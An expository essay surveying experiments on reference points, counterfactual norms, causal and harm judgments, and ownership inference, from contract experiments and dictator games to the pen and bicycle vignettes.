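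Suppose the contract allows any price from $5,000 to $8,000, the price is $6,000, and *θ* is one half. The caterer feels underpaid by $2,000 and does $1,000 worth of damage to the wedding. The host feels he has paid $1,000 too much and makes $500 worth of trouble for the caterer. Together they destroy $1,500 of value, and would have destroyed the same total at any other price in the range, because moving the price only shifts the grievance from one side to the other. A fixed price would have given neither side a grievance. But if food prices then rose sharply, that price might not cover the caterer's costs, and the caterer would not provide the dinner.

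In *Contracts as Reference Points*, Fehr, Hart and Zehnder (2011) tested the theory with students who played buyers and sellers. Each buyer chose either a fixed-price contract or a flexible one with a price range that went up to 140 points. Two sellers then competed for the contract in an auction that set either the fixed price or the bottom of the range. Chance determined whether the seller's costs were high or low. A buyer with a flexible contract then picked a price, and the seller chose normal or low quality. Low quality cost the seller an extra 5 points and the buyer 40, so a seller who cared only about money would never choose it.

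When costs were low, sellers with fixed-price contracts delivered normal quality 94 percent of the time, at an average price of 41 points. Sellers with flexible contracts did so only 75 percent of the time, even though their average price was 51. If sellers had been comparing their pay with an equal share of the gains, those with fixed prices should have retaliated more by delivering low quality, because they were paid less. The results make sense if sellers were comparing their pay with what the contract allowed. A seller with a fixed price of 41 could get no more, while a seller who received 51 under a flexible contract might have hoped for much more. Sellers also retaliated less when the experimenters lowered the top of the flexible price range from 140 to 95.

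Of the 68 sellers, 51 behaved consistently with the theory. But 27 of those 51 are only weak evidence for it, because they never chose low quality, which pure self-interest would also predict. Fehr, Hart and Zehnder's follow-up, *How Do Informal Agreements and Renegotiation Shape Contractual Reference Points?*, found that the main effect persisted when the two sides could make informal promises or renegotiate.

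### Earning, and the actions on offer

In a dictator game, one person decides how to divide some money with a stranger, who has no say. Dictators often give part of it away. In *Hardnose the Dictator*, Cherry, Frykblom and Shogren (2002) had some dictators first earn the money by answering exam questions. Most of these dictators gave nothing, while most of those who had simply received the money gave something. People seem to treat money they have earned as their own, but a windfall from an experimenter as partly the stranger's.

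*On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games* (List, 2007) varied the dictator's options. Both players received $5, and the dictator received another $5 to share or keep. About 70 percent of dictators gave something. When dictators could also take up to $5 of the other player's money, only about 10 percent gave anything, and most took some. *Dictator Game Giving* (Bardsley, 2008) also found that people gave less when they could take. The same division of money can seem stingy or restrained, depending on what else the dictator could have done. Keeping the whole extra $5 is the meanest choice in the first game, but in the second it means the dictator has chosen not to take the other player's money.

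When both players in List's experiment had worked for their money, about two-thirds of dictators neither gave nor took. Working for the money apparently strengthened both players' claims to what they had earned.

Earning an item may matter less when people trade. In one of the 1990 experiments, the winner of a simple game received a chocolate bar and could sell it to the loser. The 35 pairs made 7 sales, 40 percent of the 17.5 expected by chance. That percentage was about the same for the pens that Cornell students had received without winning anything, although the two experiments differed in other ways.

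### When unjust terms come to feel owed

If customary terms serve as a reference because they are normal, whether or not they are just, then people who have long been treated badly may come to see bad treatment as no loss. An onlooker who shares their baseline will not see a loss either, and a formal penalty tied to that baseline will shrink as it falls.

In Herz and Taubinsky's experiment, responders who had received poor offers later demanded less than those who had received good ones. The poorly treated responders may have lowered their demands, which would illustrate the danger of adapting to bad terms, or the well-treated ones may have raised theirs. The experiment can't separate these explanations because every responder had been through one of the two markets, leaving no neutral group for comparison.

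The poorly treated responders adapted only partly, if at all. In the first phase, they received about 7 percent of the money on average and saw offers worth about 14 percent. If the whole effect reflects a change in what people felt entitled to, they still felt entitled to about 40 percent. They also refused nearly a quarter of the offers in the first phase, even though a rival could accept what they turned down.

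How contract terms are set seems to affect whether people accept them. Fehr, Hart and Zehnder's *Contracts, Reference Points, and Competition* repeated the contract experiment without the auction. A computer drew prices at random from those the earlier auctions had produced, so sellers faced equally low prices. The share of sellers who delivered normal quality fell from 94 to 67 percent under fixed-price contracts but stayed at 75 percent under flexible ones. Buyers seem to have noticed, because the share choosing a fixed price fell from 21 to 9 percent over the session, whereas it had risen when auctions set the prices.

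Fehr and colleagues conclude that competition makes low prices legitimate in the sellers' eyes, but removing the auction changed more than the competition. In the auction, a seller got the contract by pressing a button to accept the displayed price. Without the auction, the computer assigned contracts to sellers who had accepted nothing. Buyers in this version also saw the price before choosing the type of contract, so a seller could blame a buyer for knowingly locking in a low price. Other research that Herz and Taubinsky cite gives some evidence that acceptance matters, since it found that terms people negotiate one-to-one can also become reference points, while terms that an experimenter assigns do not.

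Some imposed terms do become reference points, however. Herz and Taubinsky describe a laboratory study by Falk, Fehr and Zehnder in which a minimum wage kept wages higher even after the experimenters removed it. Participants may have taken the minimum as guidance from an authority about what wage was fair, which a randomly drawn price does not provide.

People seem readiest to accept poor terms that have the backing of a market or an authority, and more likely to resist when they had no part in setting the terms or can blame someone for them. This is not the same as resisting injustice, because the auction largely protected buyers from blame even when they chose fixed-price contracts that left sellers a small share of the gains. The experiments also lasted only an hour or two, so they are a poor guide to how people judge terms they have lived under for years.

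Observers can also misjudge what people feel owed if they look only at what people accept. In Herz and Taubinsky's second explanation, responders from the low-offer market still believed that half the money was rightfully theirs, but minded less when they didn't get it. They would accept the same low offers as people who had lowered their standards, but only the people with lower standards would deny that they had lost anything.

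## How norms and roles choose the alternative an outcome is compared with

Possession, experience and agreement can give people a reference point before anything goes wrong. People also make comparisons afterwards, when they imagine how an event could have turned out differently. In *Norm Theory*, Kahneman and Miller (1986) argue that these later comparisons largely determine how normal an event seems and how strongly people react to it.

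Kahneman and Miller give the example of two travelers who share a ride to the airport, get stuck in traffic and arrive 30 minutes after their flights were due to leave. One learns that his flight left on time, and the other that his was delayed and left five minutes ago. Of 138 people, 96 percent thought the second man would be more upset. Both men expected to miss their flights and did, so neither their expectations nor their situation can explain the difference. Kahneman and Miller's explanation is that it is easier to imagine making up five minutes than half an hour.

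Someone who applies the counterfactual baseline to a real case has to decide which alternative is closest to what happened. Kahneman and Miller call a feature of an event mutable when people readily imagine it being different, and they suggest that an alternative seems close when people can reach it by changing mutable features. If norms affect which features are mutable, ideas about what is normal or owed can influence a judgment even when the person judging is sincerely asking what would otherwise have happened.

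### Which alternatives come to mind

In an earlier experiment by Kahneman and Amos Tversky, people read that a teenager on drugs had driven a truck through a red light and killed a man named Jones. In one version, Jones had left work at the usual time but taken an unusual route home. In the other, he had taken his usual route but left early. Respondents then completed a sentence his family might have started with "If only". More than 80 percent of the answers that mentioned the time or the route changed whichever had been unusual.

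People also find it easier to imagine something being better than being worse. In unpublished research by Daniel Read, people who had learned a simple card game saw both players' hands and had to change one card to reverse the outcome. Most of them strengthened the losing hand rather than weakening the winning one.

Who a story is about also influences the alternative people imagine, because they tend to change that person's behavior. Kahneman and Miller think this may help explain why observers blame victims. A description of an attack often treats the attacker's behavior as given, so the reader imagines what the victim could have done differently.

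Kahneman and Miller also propose a measure of normality. Hearing about an event brings remembered and imagined cases to mind, some more strongly than others. If *A*(*x*) is the total strength with which cases of kind *x* come to mind, the normality of *x* is *A*(*x*) divided by the highest such total for any kind.

Suppose Ann often lends out her bicycle. Cases of borrowers returning it on time, on Sunday, come to mind with strength 6, and cases of them returning it late, on Wednesday, with strength 3. Sunday then has a normality of 1 and Wednesday 0.5. If another late return raises Wednesday's strength to 4, its normality rises to about 0.67, while Sunday's stays at 1. On this measure, late returns can come to seem more normal without making punctual ones seem less so. Probabilities can't behave this way because they must add up to 1, so one can't rise unless another falls.

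These comparisons can affect what people think a victim should receive. In a study by Miller and McFarland, described by Kahneman and Miller, respondents recommended compensation for a man who was shot and severely injured during a robbery. They recommended over $100,000 more if he was shot in a store he had gone to only because his regular one was closed, though they thought he was equally unlikely to be shot in either store. His injury was the same in both versions, and he would have avoided it in both if there had been no robbery. But respondents were setting payments, so they may have considered the unusual case more unfair without considering it more harmful.

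Another pair of cases distinguishes the comparison a victim makes from the criticism he gets from other people. Mr. Jones almost never picks up hitchhikers, and Mr. Smith often does. Each picks up a hitchhiker who robs him. Of 138 respondents, 88 percent expected Jones to feel more regret, but 77 percent expected other people to criticize Smith more. *The impact of past behaviour normality on regret* (2018) repeated three classic experiments on unusual and routine behavior with 684 people and reproduced the effect on regret.

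### The missing pens

What people call the cause of an event also depends on what they compare the event with. Kahneman and Miller take an example from the legal philosophers Hart and Honoré, in which a man with a stomach ulcer eats parsnips and gets indigestion. His wife says the parsnips caused it, because she is comparing that day with days when he felt fine. His doctor, who may agree with her on every fact, says the ulcer caused it, because he is comparing the man with other people.

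Knobe and Fraser (2008), in *Causal judgment and moral judgment*, tested whether a rule could influence what people choose as the cause. In their vignette, a receptionist in a philosophy department keeps pens on her desk. Administrative assistants may take them, but professors are supposed to buy their own. Both groups usually take pens, despite the receptionist's repeated emails. One morning Professor Smith and an assistant each take a pen. Later the receptionist needs to write an important message but has no pens left.

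Respondents rated one of two statements on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The average was 5.2 for the statement that Professor Smith caused the problem and 2.8 for the statement that the assistant did, even though either of them could have prevented it by leaving a pen on the desk. Professors and assistants both usually take pens, so the descriptive norm does not distinguish them either.

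Hitchcock and Knobe (2009) propose in *Cause and Norm* that when something abnormal happens, people think about what would have happened if something more normal had taken its place. If the outcome would have been different, they call the abnormal thing a cause. They are much less likely to imagine replacing a normal event with an abnormal one. So they readily imagine the professor following the rule, but seldom imagine the assistant leaving a pen she was entitled to take.

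Hitchcock and Knobe think this way of choosing causes is useful because it directs attention to sensible remedies. The department could protect its supply by making the assistant go without, but it would do better to make the professor obey the rule.

The rule affects which person's behavior people imagine changing, and therefore to whom they attribute the receptionist's loss. It does not change the size of that loss, because she would have had one pen if either person had refrained.

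### Does the alternative have to seem relevant?

Phillips, Luguri and Knobe (2015), in *Unifying morality's influence on non-moral judgments*, tested whether breaking a rule makes the alternative seem more relevant. Some of their 399 respondents read the story in which professors weren't allowed to take pens, and the rest read a version in which they were. Everyone then read a conversation in which one person suggests that Professor Smith could have left the pen, and another replies that this possibility isn't relevant. On a seven-point relevance scale based on respondents' agreement with the reply, the possibility averaged 5.08 when Smith broke a rule and 3.42 when he didn't. Their agreement that he caused the problem averaged 4.82 and 2.39 respectively.

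The relevance ratings statistically accounted for part of the rule's effect on the causal ratings. But the data also fit the opposite order, in which people first decide that Smith caused the problem and then find it relevant that he could have acted differently.

To test the order, the researchers gave another group only the version in which Smith breaks no rule. Some respondents summarized the story, while others wrote about what else he could have done. The second group agreed more that he caused the problem, by 3.04 to 2.34, though both averages are on the "disagree" side of the scale. (The paper reports 234 participants but also a statistical test that would require at least 324, so one of those figures must be wrong.)

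In their last experiment, participants read about a college football player who fails chemistry. Some had to imagine the professor giving clearer lectures and holding extra office hours, and others had to imagine him adding 30 points to each of this one student's assignments. Those who imagined better teaching agreed more that the professor had partly caused the failure (2.36 versus 1.50). But 69 of these 118 participants wrote that the student would have passed, compared with 102 of 132 in the other group. People seem to have discounted the extra points because adding them was improper, even though that alternative was more likely to change the result.

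Norms may also narrow the alternatives before people deliberately compare them with the outcome. Phillips and Cushman (2017) argue in *Morality constrains the default representation of what is possible* that people tend to leave out immoral actions when they quickly consider what could happen.

### Combining the average and the ideal

What people usually do and what they ought to do can suggest different alternatives. Hitchcock and Knobe assume that people combine the two into one sense of what is normal. Bear and Knobe (2017) tested this by asking people about the average, ideal and normal amounts of various things, including daily hours of television. People thought the normal amount of television was less than the average but more than the ideal.

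A similar mixture could set the baseline for a borrowed bicycle that is due on Sunday but that borrowers usually return on Wednesday. A person who gave equal weight to habit and duty would put the normal return time between Monday and Tuesday. A Wednesday return is three days late by the agreement, on time by habit, and about a day and a half late by the mixed standard.

Icard, Kominsky and Knobe (2017) developed the idea into a model of how strongly people regard something as a cause. In their model, people imagine a situation repeatedly, and normal events come up more often than abnormal ones. Let *p* be the probability that someone imagines a given action taking place. The strength of that action as a cause is

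(1 − *p*)*N* + *pS*.

The first term applies when the person imagines the action not happening. *N* is 1 if the outcome would then not occur, with everything else as it actually was, and 0 if it still would. The second term applies when the person imagines the action happening. *S* is the probability that the outcome still follows when the person imagines the other events afresh.

In the pen story, suppose *p* is 0.2 for the professor, who breaks the rule, and 0.8 for the assistant. *N* is 1 for both, because the problem would disappear if either of them left a pen. For the professor, *S* is the probability of imagining the assistant taking a pen, and vice versa. With these invented numbers, the model gives:

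| | Professor's strength as a cause | Assistant's strength as a cause |
|---|---|---|
| Only the assistant may take pens | 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.96 | 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.36 |
| Both may take pens (*p* = 0.8 for each) | 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.84 | 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.84 |

In the model, the rule makes the professor more of a cause and the assistant much less of one, although her behavior hasn't changed. The published ratings do not clearly show the effect on the assistant. The assistant in Knobe and Fraser's study scored 2.8, while the professor who broke no rule in Phillips and colleagues' study scored 2.39. But the ratings come from different groups of people, so comparing them is a weak test of the model.

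The model's prediction reverses when either action alone would have been enough. Suppose the desk has an alarm that goes off if anyone takes a pen, and the professor and the assistant both take one. The alarm would have gone off without the professor's action, so *N* is 0. His action was sufficient by itself, so *S* is 1. The formula reduces to *p*, which makes the professor's strength 0.2 and the assistant's 0.8. People should therefore consider the professor, who broke the rule, less of a cause than the assistant. Icard and colleagues found this kind of reversal in their experiments.

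### Who killed the plants

Suppose a homeowner hires a gardener who never waters the flowers, and they die. Most people would say that the gardener killed them. A man who walked past every day didn't water them either, and they would have lived if he had. By a simple counterfactual test, his omission is as much a cause as the gardener's, and so is everyone else's in town.

People usually find it easier to imagine someone not taking an action he took than taking one he didn't. Kahneman and Miller describe two investors who would each have been $1,200 better off holding a different company's stock. One had switched out of that stock, and the other had considered switching into it but didn't. Of 138 respondents, 92 percent thought the one who had switched would feel more regret. A role can counteract this tendency. Watering the flowers is normal for a gardener, so when he fails to do it, people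 can easily imagine him having done it.

The sampling model leads to the same result. The flowers die only if both people fail to water them, so *N* is 1 for each omission. If someone imagining the situation pictures the gardener neglecting the flowers 10 percent of the time and the passer-by neglecting them 99 percent of the time, the gardener's neglect has a strength of 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.99, or almost 1, and the passer-by's has a strength of 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.1, or about 0.11.

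A role can also create a duty to improve someone's situation, the kind of duty Raz had in mind. If the gardener's job was to plant roses and he never comes, the homeowner can compare the unchanged garden with one that has roses.

Hitchcock and Knobe report an experiment about a factory where Lauren is supposed to oil the machines and Jane is not. Lauren forgets, and a machine breaks down. Two groups of 35 people rated their agreement with a statement on a scale from 0 to 6. Agreement averaged 3.34 that Lauren caused the breakdown and 0.37 that Jane did. Since 3.34 is just above the scale's midpoint of 3, respondents were much surer that Jane hadn't caused the breakdown than that Lauren had.

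Lauren's role makes oiling the machines both her duty and something people would expect her to do, so this experiment can't show which matters more. Useful contrasts would be a neighbor who had watered the flowers for years without promising to, and a gardener who had promised to water them but had a reputation for forgetting.

Moral judgments may even affect whether people think someone acted or merely let something happen. In another vignette used by Phillips and colleagues, a doctor disconnects an unconscious homeless man from a respirator, and the man dies. He could not have lived for more than two weeks. Respondents rated the case on a scale from 1 (the doctor allowed the man's life to end) to 7 (the doctor ended it). The average was 3.01 when the doctor wanted the man to die with dignity and 4.54 when he resented spending time and resources on a "bum", although he did the same thing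 in both versions. If someone chooses a baseline by asking whether the doctor acted or stood by, moral judgment may therefore already have influenced the choice.

### Are people judging cause or accountability?

When people say that Professor Smith caused the problem, they may mean that his action contributed to it, or that he should answer for it. Samland and Waldmann (2016) argue that rules affect causal ratings because respondents are partly judging accountability. In their experiments, the effect of breaking a rule depended on whether the person knew about the rule and acted intentionally. Not knowing about a rule can make someone less accountable, but it changes neither what the action physically contributed nor how far it departed from the rule. The explanation based on relevant alternatives therefore does not readily predict this result.

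In *Two types of typicality*, Sytsma, Livengood and Rose (2012) also favor a responsibility view of causal statements. They tested how the typicality of behavior affects these statements and concluded that the prevailing account of norms and causation is seriously mistaken.

Hitchcock and Knobe had tried to answer a similar objection by testing cases in which nobody is to blame. In one vignette from their study of 3,422 respondents, a patient can receive a drug only if a pharmacist and a doctor both sign the request. The pharmacist properly confirms that the drug is in stock. The doctor also signs, although the hospital forbids using the drug for this condition, and the patient recovers. On a seven-point scale, respondents gave an average rating of 3.9 to the statement that the doctor's decision caused the recovery, and 2.5 to the same statement about the pharmacist's decision. Nobody can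 be to blame for a recovery, but people might still credit the doctor, so they may have been judging accountability in a broader sense.

The other vignette avoids this problem because it involves no people. A machine short-circuits if a red wire and a black wire touch the battery at the same time. The machine is designed so that only the black wire touches the battery, but one day both wires do. Respondents rated the red wire's contact 4.9 as a cause of the short circuit and the black wire's 2.7. People don't hold wires accountable, so at least some of the influence of norms must come from something other than accountability. But accountability could still explain much of the difference between the professor and the assistant.

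Phillips and colleagues' writing task raised the professor's causal rating without mentioning that he had broken a rule. This does not settle the matter, because asking people what else he could have done may suggest to them that he should have done it. *Resituating the Relevance of Alternatives for Attributions* (Sytsma, 2023) re-examines this evidence. The reversal in cases like the pen alarm is harder to explain as disapproval, because anyone who simply wanted to condemn the rule-breaker should call him more of a cause there too.

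*Norms in Actual Causation* (McDonald, 2024) argues that norms can influence what people call a cause without being part of causation itself. A formal definition of harm could make the same separation by using a norm-free account of causation and letting norms affect only the definition's default utility, the level of well-being below which a person counts as harmed.

The dispute over the word "cause" matters less for the results on regret and compensation, because respondents did not have to say what caused anything. But respondents in these experiments did not rate how badly the receptionist, the robbery victim or the patient had been harmed, and ratings of harm may not follow the same pattern.

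## Whether norms change judgments of harm or only of wrongdoing

People who blame Professor Smith for the missing pens may think that the receptionist suffered a worse loss because he broke a rule. Or they may think that her loss is the same whoever took the pens, and that Smith simply behaved worse than the assistant.Norms could affect how people judge a loss like hers in three ways:

- **Size.** People think the victim lost more when someone violated a norm. In terms of *b* − *w*, they may set the baseline *b* higher because others owed the victim more, or they may put the victim's final position *w* lower than it really is.
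- **Label.** People agree about the size of the loss, but they call it "harm" only if someone violated a norm.
- **Verdict.** People agree about the loss and agree that it is harm. The norm affects only whether they think someone did wrong.

More than one of these could be true. But if norms affect only judgments of wrongdoing, then judgments of harm do not depend on norms.

### Adding up the damage

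The best evidence that moral considerations can change the perceived size of a loss comes from *Intentional Harms Are Worse, Even When They're Not* (Ames and Fiske, 2013). In its first study, 80 people read about a chief executive whose bad investment cost his employees part of their pay. Some read that he had done it on purpose, and the others that it was a mistake. The employees lost the same amount in both versions, but according to Scientific American's *A "Blame Bias" Distorts Our Judgment*, people rated the harm 39 percent larger when he intended it.

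A rating of harm might include some disapproval, so Ames and Fiske also asked participants to total the harm in dollars. Participants read about farmers whose crops died when their river dried up. One group read that the cause was too little rain, and the other that a landowner had diverted the river to damage the crops. Everyone then saw the same seven costs in quick succession, such as $80 for medical care, and had to add them up, according to APS's *Budgets and Biases*.

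The correct total was $2,862. The blog post *Making the Bad Seem Worse* (2013) gives the average estimates as $2,753 for the drought and $5,120 for the deliberate diversion, which is 79 percent too high. The difference persisted when the experimenters paid people for accuracy and when people could name a separate sum to punish the landowner, so they were not just adding a punishment to their estimates. Courts rely on people to separate these two sums when awarding compensation for a loss and punitive damages for the conduct that caused it.

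People in the river study seem to have overestimated the damage itself. A higher baseline can't explain this result, because the list of costs has only one correct total. Ames and Fiske propose that people who want to blame someone exaggerate the outcome to support their case. In studies where the same person caused harm either accidentally or on purpose, the desire to blame statistically accounted for much of the difference between the two cases. They couldn't test this in the river study, since nobody was to blame for the drought.

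However, an intentional act does not always violate an entitlement. Ben acts intentionally when he steals Ann's bicycle, but also when he collects his own. Ames and Fiske showed that people's estimates of a loss can depend on what they think of the person who caused it, so people plausibly also overestimate a loss when someone violates an entitlement. Ames and Fiske did not test this.

Legal training does not seem to remove the effect of intent on judgments of harm. In *The impact of legal expertise on moral decision-making biases*, judges, attorneys and people without legal training rated how harmful various actions were on a scale from 1 to 9. The researchers matched the range of harms in the accidental and intentional cases, but all three groups rated the intentional ones as more harmful. Judges and attorneys rated accidental harms lower than the untrained group did and intentional harms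 about the same, so their gap was wider. But participants rated how harmful the *action* was, and they may have included how wrong it was to do it.

Bad intent may sometimes actually make the victim worse off. In *The Aversive Racism Theory of Cultural Appropriation*, Black and White participants rated the harm done when someone uses elements of another group's culture. Ratings averaged 4.49 when the person had bad intentions, 2.99 when the researchers specified no intention, and 2.32 when the intentions were good. Using someone's culture contemptuously also insults them, so respondents who saw more harm in it may not have been exaggerating the harm.

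### Injustice or suffering

Psychologists also disagree about how harm and wrongdoing are related. In *The Theory of Dyadic Morality* (2018), Chelsea Schein and Kurt Gray argue that people condemn an act mainly because they perceive harm in it. Schein and Gray understand harm as a mental template in which one party intentionally damages another, vulnerable party. They also argue that seeing an act as immoral makes it seem more harmful. This would explain why Ames and Fiske's participants overestimated the damage.

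Paulo Sousa, Jared Piazza and their collaborators reply that people often accept harm without condemning it. Boxers hurt each other and courts send criminals to prison, yet many people see nothing wrong in either. On their view, people condemn a harmful act when they think it is also unjust.

The psychologist Elliot Turiel claimed that people think harming someone is wrong whatever the authorities say. In *Harm, Affect, and the Moral/Conventional Distinction*, Kelly, Stich and colleagues (2007) disputed this using harder cases, such as military training and the interrogation of prisoners. In *The morality of harm*, Sousa, Holbrook and Piazza (2009) repeated a modified version of the study and looked at how participants explained their answers. They concluded that Turiel's claim holds for harmful acts that people also regard as unjust or as violations of someone's rights.

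In *Which appraisals are foundational to moral judgment?*, Piazza, Sousa and colleagues (2018) asked 155 Americans to recall something wrong that someone had done and to rate how wrong it was. Participants separately rated suffering (how far the act caused pain or reduced someone's well-being) and injustice (how unjust, unfair, selfish and dishonest it was). In a statistical model that included both sets of ratings, injustice predicted wrongness more strongly than suffering did (standardized coefficients of 0.48 and 0.29).

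In three further samples, participants rated ten short stories about acts such as kicking a dog or burning a flag. The table shows the number of stories in which each kind of rating independently predicted how wrong people thought the act was.

| Sample | Participants | Injustice | Pain or lost well-being |
|---|---|---|---|
| Americans asked how "wrong" it was | 206 | 9 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Americans asked how "morally wrong" it was | 251 | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
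| Greek students | 414 | 10 of 10 | 5 of 10 |

(In one of the seven stories in the middle row, the flag burning, people who saw more suffering thought the act *less* wrong.)

These results count against the idea that suffering alone explains why people condemn an act. But calling an act unjust, selfish and dishonest is close to calling it wrong, so it is unsurprising that these ratings predict judgments of wrongness well. The results also don't show that changing how just an act is would change whether people judge it wrong.

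Kürthy and Sousa (2024), in *The deflationary model of harm and moral wrongdoing*, tested this by having each of 888 participants read one of four stories in either a just or an unjust version. In one story, an employer declines to renew the contracts of two workers. In the just version, they are his least experienced staff and he needs the savings to become profitable. In the unjust version, they have worked exceptionally hard for a company that is already very successful, and he will make only slightly more money without them.

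Participants called the act morally wrong more often in the unjust version of every story. On a scale from 0 (no relationship) to 1 (a perfect relationship), the strength of this effect was 0.84 when a boxer threw an illegal punch, 0.81 when an experienced chess player tricked a novice into a game, and 0.63 when a woman left her boyfriend without explanation. It was only 0.29 for the employer, but the changes to that story had also done much less to make people see injustice.

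97 percent of participants agreed that the person in the story could foresee the harm. We would expect this if norms affect only the verdict, but it does not rule out the alternatives. Participants only answered yes or no about what the person could foresee, such as whether the employer knew the workers would be distressed. They could all answer yes and still think that the more deserving workers suffered more. They might have been right, since losing a job may hurt more after exceptional effort, and an illegal punch may do more damage than a legal one.

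Edward Royzman and Samuel Borislow, whose earlier experiments Kürthy and Sousa were answering, maintain in their reply (2023) that people sometimes see injustice without seeing wrongdoing. Kürthy and Sousa's data contain such answers, including 12 percent of those about a case in which someone causes another person's death to save a life. Kürthy and Sousa suggest that these respondents thought the victim did not deserve to die, but did not think the person who caused the death had acted unjustly. If so, people can think someone suffered an undeserved loss without thinking anyone did wrong, as they might after a pure accident.

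Blame does not always require a victim. In four studies, Inbar, Pizarro and Cushman, in *Benefiting From Misfortune*, found that people blamed someone for betting that a natural disaster would happen, although the bet neither caused nor was meant to cause any harm. The researchers attribute this to people's belief that the bettor has wicked desires. Schein and Gray could reply that respondents perceive some harm anyway, but that would make their theory harder to test.

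### What people call harm

Piazza and colleagues avoided the word "harmful" because they think it often means that someone caused the suffering unjustly. In an earlier study by Schein and Gray, people named an immoral act and chose whether "harmful", "unfair", "disloyal", "disobedient" or "gross" described it best. Piazza and colleagues did not test whether people use "harmful" to imply injustice, but if people do, norms affect which losses they call harm.

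Niemi and Young (2016) make a related point in a commentary on the psychologist Nick Haslam's argument that the concept of harm has been expanding. Haslam worries that calling adults victims of emotional abuse because of "angry arguments" trivializes what abused children go through. Niemi and Young observe that he also relies on a broad concept of harm, and they argue that people appeal to harm to defend what they already think is just. If so, two people might disagree about whether to call something harm because they disagree about justice, even if they agree on how much someone lost.

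Philosophers mostly study the concept of harm with invented cases. Klocksiem (2022) discusses one in which Batman does not give Robin a new set of golf clubs. Robin is worse off than he would have been with the clubs, but Batman has not harmed him. An entitlement baseline explains this, because Batman doesn't owe Robin any clubs. If Robin had already paid Batman for the clubs, withholding them would look much more like harm. But a baseline of what normally happens also explains both versions, since people rarely get free golf clubs and usually get what they have paid for.

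Normality is also hard to separate from what would otherwise have happened. *The Concept of Harm and the Significance of Normality* begins from the fact that people regret a teenager's death in an accident much more than the death of someone aged 100. Most people live well past their teens, so the teenager falls far below the norm. But the teenager would also probably have lived for decades without the accident, so a simple counterfactual comparison gives the same answer.

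Fritzsche and Unruh (2026), in *The Concept of Harm in Medical Ethics*, describe how people could disagree about harm while agreeing on the facts. They imagine three people discussing life support for a man left permanently impaired by a stroke. A neurologist compares the man's condition with death and sees no harm in continuing. The man's partner compares it with his life before the stroke and thinks that treatment may be prolonging a harm. An ethicist asks only whether the condition is bad in itself, and thinks it could be a harm whatever the alternative. Fritzsche and Unruh invented the example to illustrate theories of harm, so it is not evidence of how real doctors and families think.

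Kopec and Bruner's *No Harm Done* (2021) provides some experimental evidence for the counterfactual comparison. They studied choices that also determine who will be affected. Philosophers worry about such choices because the people who end up with a bad outcome can't complain that a different choice would have been better for them, since it would have affected someone else instead. Participants tended to act more selfishly in these cases. Kopec and Bruner suggest that this may be because many people think they cannot harm someone they do not make worse off. But they inferred this from participants' choices, and people may also be more selfish when they can't picture a particular victim.

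### An experiment that would separate the possibilities

None of these researchers kept the loss the same, varied only what the victim was owed, and then asked separately about harm, wrongness and compensation. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment, although the relevant work is scattered across several fields, so one could easily have gone unnoticed.

Suppose Ann and Ben own a bicycle together and have agreed who gets it on which days. On Tuesday morning Ben rides off on it. Ann expected to use it, so she has to walk to work, arrives an hour late and loses $20 in pay. Half of the respondents read that Tuesday was Ann's day, and the other half read that it was Ben's and she had misread the schedule. What happens to Ann is the same in both versions. The table shows how answers should change when Tuesday is Ann's day instead of Ben's.

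| What norms affect | How much did Ann lose? | Was Ann harmed? | Did Ben do wrong? | What does Ben owe her? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | More | More often yes | More often yes | More |
| Label | No change | More often yes | More often yes | More |
| Verdict only | No change | No change | More often yes | More |

Compensation would rise in every row, so studies that measure only compensation can't distinguish the three. Judgments of wrongness and punishment can also differ. In experiments described in *The behavioral and neural basis of empathic blame*, the severity of the outcome affected punishment more than wrongness. Asking people to share the victim's pain also made them punish an accidental harm-doer more, but did not make them judge the act more wrong. It would be safest to put each question to a different group of respondents.

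The experimenters should also vary what Ben believes. He might take the bicycle on Ann's day because he has misread the schedule, or take it on his own day while thinking it is hers. If ratings of harm depend on whose day it really is, people are probably using Ann's entitlement as the baseline. If they depend on what Ben believes, people are more likely to be exaggerating the loss because they want to blame him. The two stories should not make Ann seem a better or worse person, because *Mental states* (Kupfer, Fessler and colleagues, 2026) lists a victim's perceived deservingness among the things that affect moral judgment.

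The wording of the first question also matters. "How much did Ann lose?" lets respondents choose their own baseline, while "How much less money does Ann have than if she had ridden to work?" specifies one. If answers differ between the versions only on the open question, Ann's entitlement has changed the baseline people use. If they differ on both questions, people are misjudging the damage itself, as they did with the farmers' crops.

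## Ownership and why penalties on physical change cannot see it

In the experiment with the shared bicycle, who was entitled to use it on Tuesday is an institutional fact, as ownership is. The philosopher John Searle described such facts with the general form "X counts as Y in context C." A printed piece of paper counts as money among people who accept it as money, and a bicycle Ann bought counts as hers among people who accept that buying something makes you its owner.

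People mostly accept the general rule of ownership, not each application of it. If Ann has a second bicycle that her neighbors have never heard of, it is still hers, because the rule they accept covers it.

Owning something also means having certain rights over it, and different people can hold different rights over the same thing. In *That's Mine! Learning Ownership Relations and Norms for Robots*, Tan, Brawer and Scassellati (2018) note that the law often treats ownership as a collection of rights and duties that several people can share. For example, while Ann is borrowing Ben's bicycle, she may ride it but not sell it.

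### How people work out who owns what

People have to infer who owns an object, and most of their clues concern its past.

A young child who sees a boy play with a ball, and then a girl play with it, tends to think that the ball is the boy's. Friedman and Neary (2008), in *Determining who owns what*, explain this with a first possession heuristic: people assume that the first person to possess an object owns it. Preschoolers applied this rule, but they were unsure whether a toy given as a gift belonged to the giver or the recipient. They tended to choose the recipient if the toy came in a wrapped box.

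In *First possession, history, and young children's ownership judgments*, Friedman, van de Vondervoort and colleagues report two experiments, the first with 85 children aged three to five. The results suggest that children use first possession as evidence of what happened earlier, rather than treating it as ownership in itself. If a boy is the first to have a ball, for example, they may infer that he probably brought it with him.

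The heuristic resembles the principle in property law that earlier possessors have a better claim than later ones. In *First Possession Beyond the Law*, Friedman and Neary suggest that people assume the first person *known* to have possessed an object is its owner. The judgment therefore depends on how much of the object's history someone has seen. An onlooker who first notices Ann's bicycle when the thief is riding it will assume he owns it.

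In *Young children's understanding of violations of property rights*, Rossano, Rakoczy and Tomasello (2011) had an adult take an object for himself and then try to throw it away. They varied only whether the object belonged to him, to the child who was watching, or to someone else. Children aged two and three often protested when the object was their own, but only the three-year-olds protested more when it was someone else's than when it was the adult's. A child could protest about her own object because she wants to keep it, so the protests on behalf of other people are better evidence that three-year-olds understand property as a set of rules.

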